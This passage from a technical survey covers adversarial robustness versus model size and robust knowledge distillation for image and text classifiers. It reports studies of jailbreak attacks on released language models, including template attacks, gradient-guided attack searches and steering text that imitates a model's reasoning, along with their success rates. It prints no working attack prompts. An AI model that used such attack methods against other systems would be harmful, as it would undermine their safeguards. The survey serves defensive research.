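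Adversarial training made the pattern much clearer. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall, because each round used more compute. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

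Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to estimate how much compute and data this hardening takes. For Pythia spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is now the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42. A model a tenth of the size would therefore need about a quarter of the compute but 2.6 times as many examples. Hardening took a small share of the original training compute at every size, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated the estimates for those models. Canale's estimate for the four sizes that shared one procedure is too uncertain to show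 whether it did.

Small models did worse than large ones when the test attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string nine-tenths of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. The quality of the training attack also mattered at every size. Canale found that no model trained only on random strings cut the gradient-guided attack's success rate to the 10% target, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

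Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's computing with the developer's. For a model of fixed size, they measured how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input, A, after the developer has spent D on adversarial training. Their results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute an attacker needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. By the same trend, replacing a large parent with a small variant would increase the attacker's advantage.

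### Why released models show no such pattern

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They tested the models with five sets of harmful requests, 56 jailbreak techniques, and text imitating a model's own reasoning, added to steer it towards compliance. Each model's score was its worst result under these steering attacks, averaged over the five sets. They found no consistent relation between size and safety. Larger models did worse in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled families, and better in the Gemma family. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B.

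Size doesn't reliably predict robustness in other comparisons of released models either. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% on one with 8 billion, and 62.0% on a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports an average attack success rate above 40% for 61% of the small models tested. Two StableLM chat models with 1.6 billion parameters answered 76% and 61% of plain harmful requests, about four times the rate of the 12-billion version. But the small Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 models did considerably better than most. Results for specialised models are similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three models that grade chatbot answers, with 1, 3 and 8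 billion parameters, and the 3-billion model was generally the hardest to fool.

These findings are compatible with those of Howe and colleagues, who gave models of different sizes similar training. Released models differ in safety training as well as size, and Li and colleagues note that neither the data nor the methods are comparable across families. Within the Mistral family, the attack success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 was 40.2% lower than that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but the company had two years to improve its training in between. Trends within a family can also rest on very few models, such as the Gemma trend, which comes from two.

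The effect of size also depends on the kind of attack. Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests and found larger models consistently more robust, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite trend for Qwen. Howe and colleagues searched for attacks on each model, while Li and colleagues used the same prompts on all of them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran both a gradient-guided attack and a low-compute attack based on ready-made jailbreak templates on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and several training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

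| Model | Success of gradient-guided attack within 10 steps | Success of template attack within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 31% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after further training on preferred answers | 52% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after further training on tasks with checkable answers | 54% | 90% |

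Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the template attack's success rate by only 5 points, while later training at a constant 8 billion parameters raised it by 40. *aiXamine* (2026) compares model sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and likewise attributes differences in safety mainly to training, though it suggests that very small models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles.

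Greater ability can help an attacker. Canale cites earlier work in which jailbreaks that filled a long prompt with examples of compliance needed fewer examples to succeed on larger models. Reasoning before answering can also reverse the effect of size. On one of Li and colleagues' request sets, without the steering text, Qwen3-32B gave fewer harmful responses than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly (7.0% against 8.8%), but more when both reasoned first (21.9% against 15.6%). The scoring counts harmful reasoning as a failure even if the final answer is a refusal, which accounts for part of that increase.

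### What to infer from a variant's size

Developers can expect attacks on a smaller variant to take less computing, because each step of an automated search requires less. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, the gradient-guided attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much. Developers can also expect a smaller model to need more adversarial examples in training, and should test it on attacks that differ from those it was trained on.

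A variant's parameter count isn't enough to predict its attack success rate, or even whether it is more or less robust than its parent. A larger model from another family isn't a safer choice by default either. The evidence from adversarial training at controlled sizes comes from classifiers, so it can't be used to predict how often a small chatbot will still refuse harmful requests.

Comparing a weak student with a model of the same size that was hardened directly can show whether size or distillation caused the weakness. Canale's figures suggest that the extra hardening run is practical, at least for text classifiers. The developer should train both models with several random seeds, since chance alone can produce a large gap between them. If the two are equally robust but less robust than the parent, the developer should try a better hardening method, such as raising the perturbation radius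 gradually, before concluding that size is the cause.

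## Distilling a robust image classifier

In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, the distilled MobileNetV2 student was less robust than its size allowed. Distilled from a ResNet18 teacher using only unaltered images, it labelled 38.21% of attacked images correctly, while a MobileNetV2 that was adversarially trained directly reached 46.90%. The directly trained network also beat the teacher's 44.46%, although ResNet18 has about five times as many weights. The loss of robustness from distillation was much greater with other teachers.

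### Clean distillation

Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger teacher, a WideResNet with 46.2 million weights compared with MobileNetV2's 2.3 million. They trained one WideResNet with ordinary adversarial training and another with TRADES, a variant that also penalises any difference between a network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions of an image. They also tried CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

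| Teacher | Data set | Teacher's robust accuracy | MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 44.46% | 38.21% | 86% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 5.46% | 12% |
| WideResNet (TRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 56.61% | 21.69% | 38% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 28.36% | 1.30% | 5% |

The first two teachers are almost equally robust, yet one student kept 86% of its teacher's robustness and the other kept 12%. A teacher's robustness is therefore a poor guide to how robust a student will be after clean distillation. The CIFAR-100 student also did poorly on unaltered images, labelling only 25.54% of them correctly.

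Clean distillation does not directly constrain how the student behaves around the training images, where attackers search. Training the student on more points around them helps. A MobileNetV2 student reached 32.05% without cropping or mirroring of the training images and 38.21% with both. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher raised this only to 38.33%. Temperature had little effect. Every setting tried from 10 to 100 gave between 38% and 39%, and a temperature of 1 gave 35.44%.

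The weight on the true labels mattered far more. With the ResNet18 teacher, lowering α, the weight on matching the teacher, from 1.00 to 0.99 cut the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. Robust accuracy fell to 9.65% at an α of 0.95 and 2.73% at 0.50. Ordinary distillation often includes the true labels because they improve accuracy. Panferov and colleagues used a teacher weight of 0.90 for their language models, and at that weight Goldblum and colleagues' image classifier had a robust accuracy of only 7.96%.

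The same change raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.86% at α = 1.00 to 91.58% at α = 0.95, compared with the teacher's 76.54%. A likely explanation is that the true labels led the student to use fine patterns that adversarial training had taught the teacher to ignore. These patterns help predict the class, but an attacker can easily alter them. The student that kept 12% of its WideResNet teacher's robustness was also more accurate than that teacher on unaltered images, at 92.49% compared with 84.41%. When a student is much more accurate than its hardened teacher on ordinary inputs, there is therefore reason to suspect that it has lost its robustness.

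A student can be more accurate than its teacher on unaltered images and still have almost none of the teacher's robustness. Melis and colleagues distilled a hardened seven-layer network into another of the same design, using only unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and tested both with AutoAttack. With perturbations limited to 8/255 in both training and testing, the student was 2.37 points more accurate than the teacher on unaltered images, but its robust accuracy was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. With a limit of 2/255, the student's robust accuracy was 30.72% and the teacher's was 72.41%. The student therefore retained 42% of the teacher's robust accuracy at the smaller limit, compared with about 1% at the larger one.

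Melis and colleagues used a different network and a temperature of 1, so they did not retest the student that had kept 86%. But Goldblum and colleagues tested that student only with PGD, so the 86% is not reliable until someone tests the student with a stronger attack.

### Robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), attacks the student throughout training. Its objective is

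$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^t(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

where δ is the permitted change that most raises the student's loss on the correct label. The only difference from clean distillation is that the student receives x + δ in the first term. The teacher still receives x. For each batch of images, training goes through four steps:

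1. Run a 10-step PGD attack on the current student to find a δ for each image.
2. Take the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image. The developer can compute these in advance, because they don't depend on the attack.
3. Measure how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's, and add the true-label term if α is below 1.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the total, then attack the adjusted student on the next batch.

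With the ResNet18 teacher, the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 38.21% under clean distillation to 50.22%. With the TRADES WideResNet teacher, it rose from 21.69% to 50.42% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.30% to 27.64% on CIFAR-100, close to the teacher's 28.36%. Direct adversarial training gave MobileNetV2 46.90% on CIFAR-10 and 22.80% on CIFAR-100. Using true labels still lowered robustness, though less than in clean distillation. With the TRADES teacher, robust accuracy was 46.28% at α = 0.95 and 25.18% at α = 0.70.

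The first of these students has a retention of 113%, so it didn't get all its robustness from the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with an ordinary ResNet18 as the teacher. That teacher fails on every attacked image, but its student still reached 44.61%. The hardened teacher therefore added only about 6 points, and the rest came from attacking the student during training. Robust distillation is in effect a second hardening run, with the teacher's probabilities as more informative labels. Melis and colleagues prove that, for a given attacked image, matching the teacher's output on the unaltered image changes the student's weights exactly as adversarial training would if the teacher's probabilities replaced the correct label.

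ARD also takes about as long as direct adversarial training. On a single graphics card, ARD took 41.06 hours and adversarial training 41.09, compared with 5.13 for clean distillation. Goldblum and colleagues offer a faster version that uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights. It took 5.15 hours and gave a robust accuracy of 37.07%, compared with 21.69% from clean distillation with the same teacher and 23.13% from adversarial training with the same shortcut. That is still 13 points below full ARD. Reducing the attack steps from 10 to 4 saves less time but only lowers robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.49%, and it slightly raises accuracy on unaltered images.

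The 2019 tests included PGD with 1,000 steps, which lowered the student's score only to 49.98%, and PGD with 100 random restarts. But all the attacks followed gradients, so they could have missed gradient masking. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later used ARD to train a MobileNetV2 student from a TRADES WideResNet teacher and tested it with AutoAttack. The student scored 48.34%, about 2.5 points less than under PGD, so most of its robustness was real. The teacher scored 53.08%, so the student kept 91% of the teacher's robust accuracy.

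ARD's advantage over direct hardening was smaller, however. A MobileNetV2 that Zi and colleagues hardened directly with TRADES reached 47.17%, 1.2 points less than the ARD student. For ResNet-18, ARD and TRADES both reached 49.2%.

### What later methods change

Later methods still attack the student but change the attack's objective or the student's training target. RSLAD, by Zi and colleagues, uses no true labels. Its attack alters each image to push the student's output as far as possible from the teacher's output on the original image, and the student learns to match that teacher output on both versions. This raised the AutoAttack score to 50.17% for MobileNetV2 and 51.49% for ResNet-18.

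Zi and colleagues tested the changes separately on ResNet-18. ARD with the same longer training reached 49.70%. Changing only the attack gave 50.35%, changing only the training loss gave 49.94%, and changing both gave 51.49%, so most of the gain needed both. The labels also had to come from a hardened teacher. The score fell to 42.87% with an ordinary teacher's probabilities and to 47.88% with true labels softened by a fixed amount.

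A hardened teacher can still misclassify images altered to attack the student, because it was trained on attacks against itself. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces IAD, a method that varies how much the student learns from the teacher. If the teacher is right on the attacked image, the student learns only from the teacher's output. If the teacher is right only on the unaltered image, the student learns from both the teacher's output and its own. If the teacher is wrong on both images, the student learns only from its own output.

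True labels can also help if the student learns them on attacked images. In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022), AKD mixes the correct label with the teacher's probabilities and trains the student to produce that mixture on the attacked image. When label mixing was added to RSLAD, shifting weight from the teacher to the true labels raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness, and roughly equal weights gave a good balance. ARD, by contrast, applies its true-label term only to unaltered images, and with equal weights, Goldblum and colleagues' student had a robust accuracy of 13.09%.

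ARD and RSLAD also give the student a fixed target for every point around an image, although the teacher's own output varies from point to point. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that this makes the student too smooth and costs it accuracy. Their method, AdaAD, searches for the point where student and teacher disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher's output at that same point:

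$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,T(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Goldblum and colleagues had tried training the student to match the teacher's output on attacked images and found that this lowered both kinds of accuracy. But their attack was still designed to move the student away from the correct label, whereas AdaAD's is designed to make the student disagree with the teacher.

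The point where the student and teacher disagree most need not be one the student misclassifies, so the search can go further from the image. When Huang and colleagues widened the training limit from 8/255 to 32/255, the other methods' AutoAttack scores fell below 40%, while AdaAD's rose to 54.23% for ResNet-18, or 94% of the teacher's 57.71%. However, AdaAD requires more computation because every attack step has to compute gradients through the teacher as well. A pass through a WideResNet takes about 70 times as many operations as one through MobileNetV2, so the teacher would account for most of the computation.

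*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared these methods under the same conditions. The table shows the AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet teacher that scored 57.71%. It includes IGDM, which adds gradient matching to another method, and Lee and Chung's SAAD, which gives some training images more weight than others.

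| Method | The attack in training looks for | On the attacked image, the student matches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | the highest loss on the correct label | the teacher's output on the unaltered image | 48.78% |
| IAD | the highest loss on the correct label | that output, or partly or wholly the student's own | 48.67% |
| AKD | the highest loss on the correct label | a mixture of the teacher's output and the correct label | 49.03% |
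| RSLAD | the greatest distance from the teacher's output on the unaltered image | the teacher's output on the unaltered image | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | the greatest disagreement at the same point | the teacher's output at that point | 52.43% |
| IGDM | depends on the method it is added to | the same, plus the teacher's gradients | 52.55% |
| SAAD | depends on the method it is added to | as IGDM, with weighted images | 52.69% |

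The last three results are too close to rank. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each score has a margin of error of about one point either way. The 3.65-point difference between ARD and AdaAD is more substantial.

How much any of these methods improves on direct hardening depends on how well the comparison model was trained. Lee and Chung's TRADES ResNet-18 scored 46.46%, about 6 points below the best students. The TRADES ResNet-18s trained by Zi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues scored 49.2%, which would halve the gain. The gain also depends on the teacher. With a much more robust teacher (73.71%), all six earlier methods produced a ResNet-18 less robust than the TRADES model.

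### Matching the teacher's gradients

Another approach avoids searching for attacks. Two networks can give the same output on an image but react very differently to a small change in it. Suppose both score the correct class 2 points above the next, and a certain change to the image reduces the teacher's lead by 10 points per unit and the student's by 100. A change of 8/255, or about 0.03 units, leaves the teacher with a lead of 1.7 points, but the student now scores the wrong class more than a point higher. Clean distillation doesn't directly prevent this, because it compares the networks' outputs and not how quickly those outputs change with the image.

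Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, add the slopes to the clean distillation loss:

$$\lambda_1 L_S(x,y) + \lambda_2\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t(x)\big) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x L_S(x,y) - \nabla_x L_T(x,y)\big\|_2$$

Here L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on the correct label, and the λs are weights. The last term is small when the same changes to the image raise both losses by similar amounts.

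Shao and colleagues prove that a student trained this way is at least as robust as its teacher on the training images if two assumptions hold. The student's whole loss must be zero on every training image, and both networks must be linear throughout the region in which the teacher is robust. A student that matches the teacher's output and slope at the centre of such a region then matches the teacher everywhere in it.

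No real network fully meets the first assumption. The loss on the correct label is zero only if the network gives that label a probability of exactly 100%, and the usual conversion from scores to probabilities never produces that value. The second assumption becomes less realistic as the permitted change grows.

Shao and colleagues also derive a bound that needs neither assumption. It limits the gap between the student's and teacher's losses under attack to the sum of their losses on the unaltered image, the mismatch in slopes multiplied by the radius, and each network's departure from linearity. At 8/255, the student's average departure from linearity was 10.3 after clean distillation, 4.9 with gradient matching and 3.0 after ARD. This order matches the networks' measured robustness, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much, since all three values exceed 2.3, the loss of a network that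 guesses at random among ten classes.

The measured results fall well short of the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet teacher had 56.68% accuracy under PGD attack. Gradient matching raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under the same attack from 5.97% to 17.81%. ARD reached 20.73%, and the better of two combinations of ARD with gradient matching reached 27.50%. Training gave half the weight to true labels for all these students, which explains why ARD fell so far below the 50.42% that Goldblum and colleagues reported. In return, the students labelled more than 90% of unaltered images correctly.

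Gradient matching may be more useful on large data sets, where attacking every training image takes a lot of compute. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, ARD was very slow and did not converge in Shao and colleagues' set-up. With gradient matching, a ResNet18 student scored 31.9% under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.003 (less than 1/255), compared with 42.5% for its ResNet50 teacher. At 0.01, the student scored 3.9% and the teacher 30.0%. The student thus retained 75% of the teacher's robust accuracy at the smaller limit but only 13% at the larger one, so a developer who tested only at the smaller limit would badly overestimate how much robustness the student retains.

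*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) introduces IGDM, which adds gradient matching to distillation methods that attack the student. It reports that students whose gradients are closer to the teacher's also match its outputs better under both adversarial and random changes to the input. In Lee and Chung's tests, the benefit over AdaAD ranged from almost nothing to 2.9 points, depending on the teacher, student and data set.

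### A text classifier that inherited almost nothing

In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to transfer robustness from BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to a smaller student model. They trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive and attacked it with TextFooler, which changes words in a review until the model gives the wrong answer. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under this attack from 12.4% to 21.3%. They then distilled both versions into students with 6.4 million parameters. Under attack, the student of the adversarially trained BERT scored 7.3%, and the student of the ordinary one 7.1%.

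Plain retention is 7.3 ÷ 21.3, or 34%, but the student would have had almost all of that robustness anyway. Adjusted for the unhardened student, retention is (7.3 − 7.1) ÷ (21.3 − 7.1), or about 1%. Adding the adversarial examples from BERT's own training to the distillation data made little difference, with the two students then scoring 7.9% and 7.6%. Goldblum and colleagues' student likewise gained almost nothing from attacks made on its teacher. Both experiments differ from robust distillation, which searches for new attacks on the student as it learns.

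Adversarial training after distillation raised the small student's accuracy under attack to 22.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.0% to 73.4%. Guo and colleagues got stronger results by searching for a better student design. Their best model on this task, with 24 million parameters, scored 45.8% under attack and 84.1% on unaltered reviews, even though its teacher was the ordinary BERT. But they used TextFooler both to choose the design and to test it, so the model may be less robust to other attacks. The failure of robustness to transfer is also only one result, from a single task and a weakly hardened teacher.

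### Distilling for provable robustness

Although each variant needs its own proof of robustness, a hardened teacher can help to train a student that a verification program can certify. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, combines robust distillation with the upper bound from interval propagation:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

In this formula, α is the weight on L_interval, the student's loss if every class score takes its worst value within the computed range. The first term preserves accuracy and resistance to attacks, and the second makes the student easier to certify.

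Melis and colleagues argue that a teacher's probabilities suit this purpose better than true labels because they set a finite target for the gap between the student's scores. If the teacher gives dog 0.87 and wolf 0.12, the student's loss is lowest when its score for dog exceeds its score for wolf by ln(0.87 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. With true labels, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

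| Data set and limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

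Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the verification program proves the network robust. The teachers' figures are estimates because the program failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The students kept 87 to 94% of their teachers' accuracy under AutoAttack, but making them provably robust at 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points.

Most of the certified accuracy comes from the interval term rather than the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best earlier method without distillation reached 64.41%, less than a point below AD-CERT. At 8/255, a network with a specialised design reached 40.39% without a teacher, 4.5 points more than AD-CERT. How the student learns from the teacher still matters. In a comparison at 2/255 with the same teacher and verifier, matching the teacher's outputs gave 65.20% certified accuracy, while a method that matched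 its internal features gave 59.80%.

The weight on the interval term, α, needs careful tuning. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Lowering α steadily improved accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also improved at first, but collapsed once α fell below a certain point. Testing with AutoAttack alone would not reveal this collapse, so a developer who needs proofs has to run the verification program on each student. The students in this study were the same size as their teachers, so the results don't show how much certified accuracy a smaller student could reach.

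## Choosing a teacher whose robustness transfers

The most robust teacher that Lee and Chung tested on CIFAR-10 produced one of the least robust students. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, but the ResNet-18 student distilled from it with RSLAD reached only 44.07%, or 60% of the teacher's accuracy. A weaker teacher with 56.94% accuracy produced a student with 52.21%, or 92% of its teacher's accuracy. The stronger teacher's student was even less robust than the ResNet-18 that Lee and Chung adversarially trained directly with TRADES.

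This contradicts the intuition, described in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, that the teacher's robustness matters most because the student learns to match the teacher's outputs. The table shows four teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of hardened models. Each teacher is named after the lead author of the work that produced it.

| Teacher | Number of weights | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
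|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| Rebuffi | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Gowal | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Chen | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |

### The size gap between teacher and student

Zi and colleagues reported a milder form of the problem in 2021 and named it robust saturation. They used RSLAD to distil ResNet-18 students from six teachers of different sizes. Moving from a ResNet-18 teacher to a WideResNet with 46 million weights raised the student's AutoAttack score from 50.75% to 51.49%. The largest teacher was more robust than that WideResNet (57.20% against 53.08%), but its student scored only 50.27%. Zi and colleagues concluded that a very large teacher becomes too complex for a small student to learn from, and recommended a moderately large one.

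The evidence for this explanation is weak. The total drop is 1.2 points, close to the margin of error on 10,000 test images. The two largest teachers also came from another research group, so the training method changed along with the size.

Lee and Chung later distilled ResNet-18 students from 15 teachers, using six methods for each, and found no consistent relation between a teacher's size and its students' robustness. Four teachers shared a design with 36 million weights, but their students' average scores ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%. For three teachers with 267 million weights, the averages ranged from 46.4% to 50.2%. One teacher was a ResNet-18, the same size as its students, and they averaged only 45.4%.

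### Confident teachers and overfitted students

The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers, whose students did worst, were very confident on images altered to fool the student. Lee and Chung measured confidence by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when the teacher gives one class a probability of 100%. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of about 2.30 when all are equally likely.

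Students of the confident teachers suffered from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks partway through training and then declines on new images. Soft labels normally help prevent this, but the benefit disappears when a teacher assigns almost 100% probability to the correct class, because its soft label is then in effect the true label.

To study the link, Lee and Chung trained students on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions under attack. Let y be the correct label, ŷ one student's prediction and ȳ a kind of average prediction across students. The expected loss under attack then splits into three parts:

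$$\text{label noise} + \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar{y}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})\big]$$

The last part, the adversarial variance, is large when the students' predictions depend heavily on which images they happened to train on.

| Teacher | Adversarial variance | Student's fall from its peak under PGD | Share of attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.006 | 0.15 points | 98% |
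| Rebuffi | 0.027 | 0.20 points | 68% |
| Bartoldson | 0.083 | 5.44 points | 20% |
| Gowal | 0.306 | 7.01 points | 15% |

Comparing four teachers can't establish a cause, since they differ in many ways. Lee and Chung also changed the confidence of a single teacher, the Rebuffi model, by mixing the true labels into its outputs. The variance rose steadily as they increased the proportion of true labels.

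### Attacks that transfer from student to teacher

The table's last column gives the share of training images on which an attack found on the student also affects the teacher. Let δ_S be the change to an image x that an attack finds on the student, and δ_T the change it finds on the teacher. The student's attack transfers if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

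In words, the teacher's output on the image attacked to fool the student must be at least as close to its output on the image attacked to fool the teacher as to its output on the unaltered image. The teacher can meet this condition and still label the image correctly. Even on the attacked images where they were least certain, the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers labelled more than 94% correctly.

Across the 15 teachers, those with a higher share generally had more robust students, though not always. One teacher with a share of 81% had students that averaged 48.8%, while the Rebuffi teacher's students averaged 50.2%. The share also has a practical drawback for choosing a teacher, because the developer can't measure it without a student to attack.

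Lee and Chung's main use for the idea is in their SAAD method. Simply discarding the images on which attacks don't transfer brought no benefit. With the Bartoldson teacher, a student that trained only on the 4,839 transferring images after a warm-up on all 50,000 scored 44.00%, against 44.42% with the full data. SAAD instead keeps every image and multiplies its distillation loss by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version:

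$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\; L_{\text{distil}}(x_i,\delta_i)$$

Here N is the number of images and δ_i is the attack on image i. Entropy replaces the exact transfer test because finding δ_T for every image would require attacking the teacher as well. Given one image on which the attack transfers and one on which it doesn't, entropy ranks the pair correctly only about 77% of the time.

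With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD raised the ResNet-18 student's score to 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. With the Gowal teacher, the scores were 50.35% and 44.76%. Some of this gain comes from SAAD's use of weight averaging, a standard technique that averages the student's weights over the later part of training. When Lee and Chung added it to the earlier methods too, the best of them reached 48.18% with the Gowal teacher, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2. Even with SAAD, neither teacher's student matched the 52.21% that the Chen teacher's student reached with plain RSLAD. A developer who has several teachers available should therefore pick a suitable one first. SAAD is more useful when the teacher is fixed, such as when a company derives variants from its only hardened model.

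### Images that a small network can't learn robustly

A teacher's confidence explains how it harms a student, but not why it does so only on some images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm to training images that a large network can learn to classify robustly but a small one can't.

To find these images, they trained 60 models of each network design, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They then attacked each model, at its peak robust accuracy, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An image counted as robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 models misclassified it under attack.

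| Network | Robustly unlearnable images |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 (36 million weights) | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 (46 million weights) | 1,559 |

The paper gives the same figure of 1,559 for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100, so one of the two may be a copying error. The trend doesn't depend on this figure, since WRN-28-10 has a similar count. The count also depends on the attack's limit. For ResNet-18, it falls from 5,217 at 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

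A further experiment suggests that small networks memorise these images without learning anything useful from them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the whole set with ordinary adversarial training. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the mislabelled images, and its robust accuracy on new images changed over training just as it had with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously damaged its robustness.

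The resulting loss of robustness doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. Between the peak and the end of adversarial training, the ResNet-18 lost its robustness on about 10% of the test images, but it still labelled more than 95% of those images correctly when they were unaltered.

### The good and the bad teacher

Lee and Chung explain this theoretically with a simplified two-class problem. Each artificial image has several patches, one with a signal and the rest with random noise. The signal in most images is a feature u that the student can use, but in a few it is a feature v that the student can't detect.

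Both teachers in the theory are robust and confident on images with u. On images with v, the good teacher assigns each class a probability of 50%, while the bad teacher assigns the correct class almost 100%. The "bad" teacher is more capable than the good one, and the label refers only to its effect on this student.

The difference shows in the slope of the distillation loss. If s is the student's score in favour of the correct class, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the probability it gives that class, and q the teacher's probability for the same class, then

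$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sigma(s) - q$$

On an image with v, the student's score s starts near 0, so σ(s) is about 0.5. With the good teacher, q is also 0.5, so the slope is about zero and training leaves the score near 0. With the bad teacher, q is close to 1 and the slope is about −0.5, so training keeps pushing the score up. Since the student can't detect v, it can raise the score only by memorising the noise in that image. An attacker can then add a little of the memorised pattern to a new image and change the label the student gives it.

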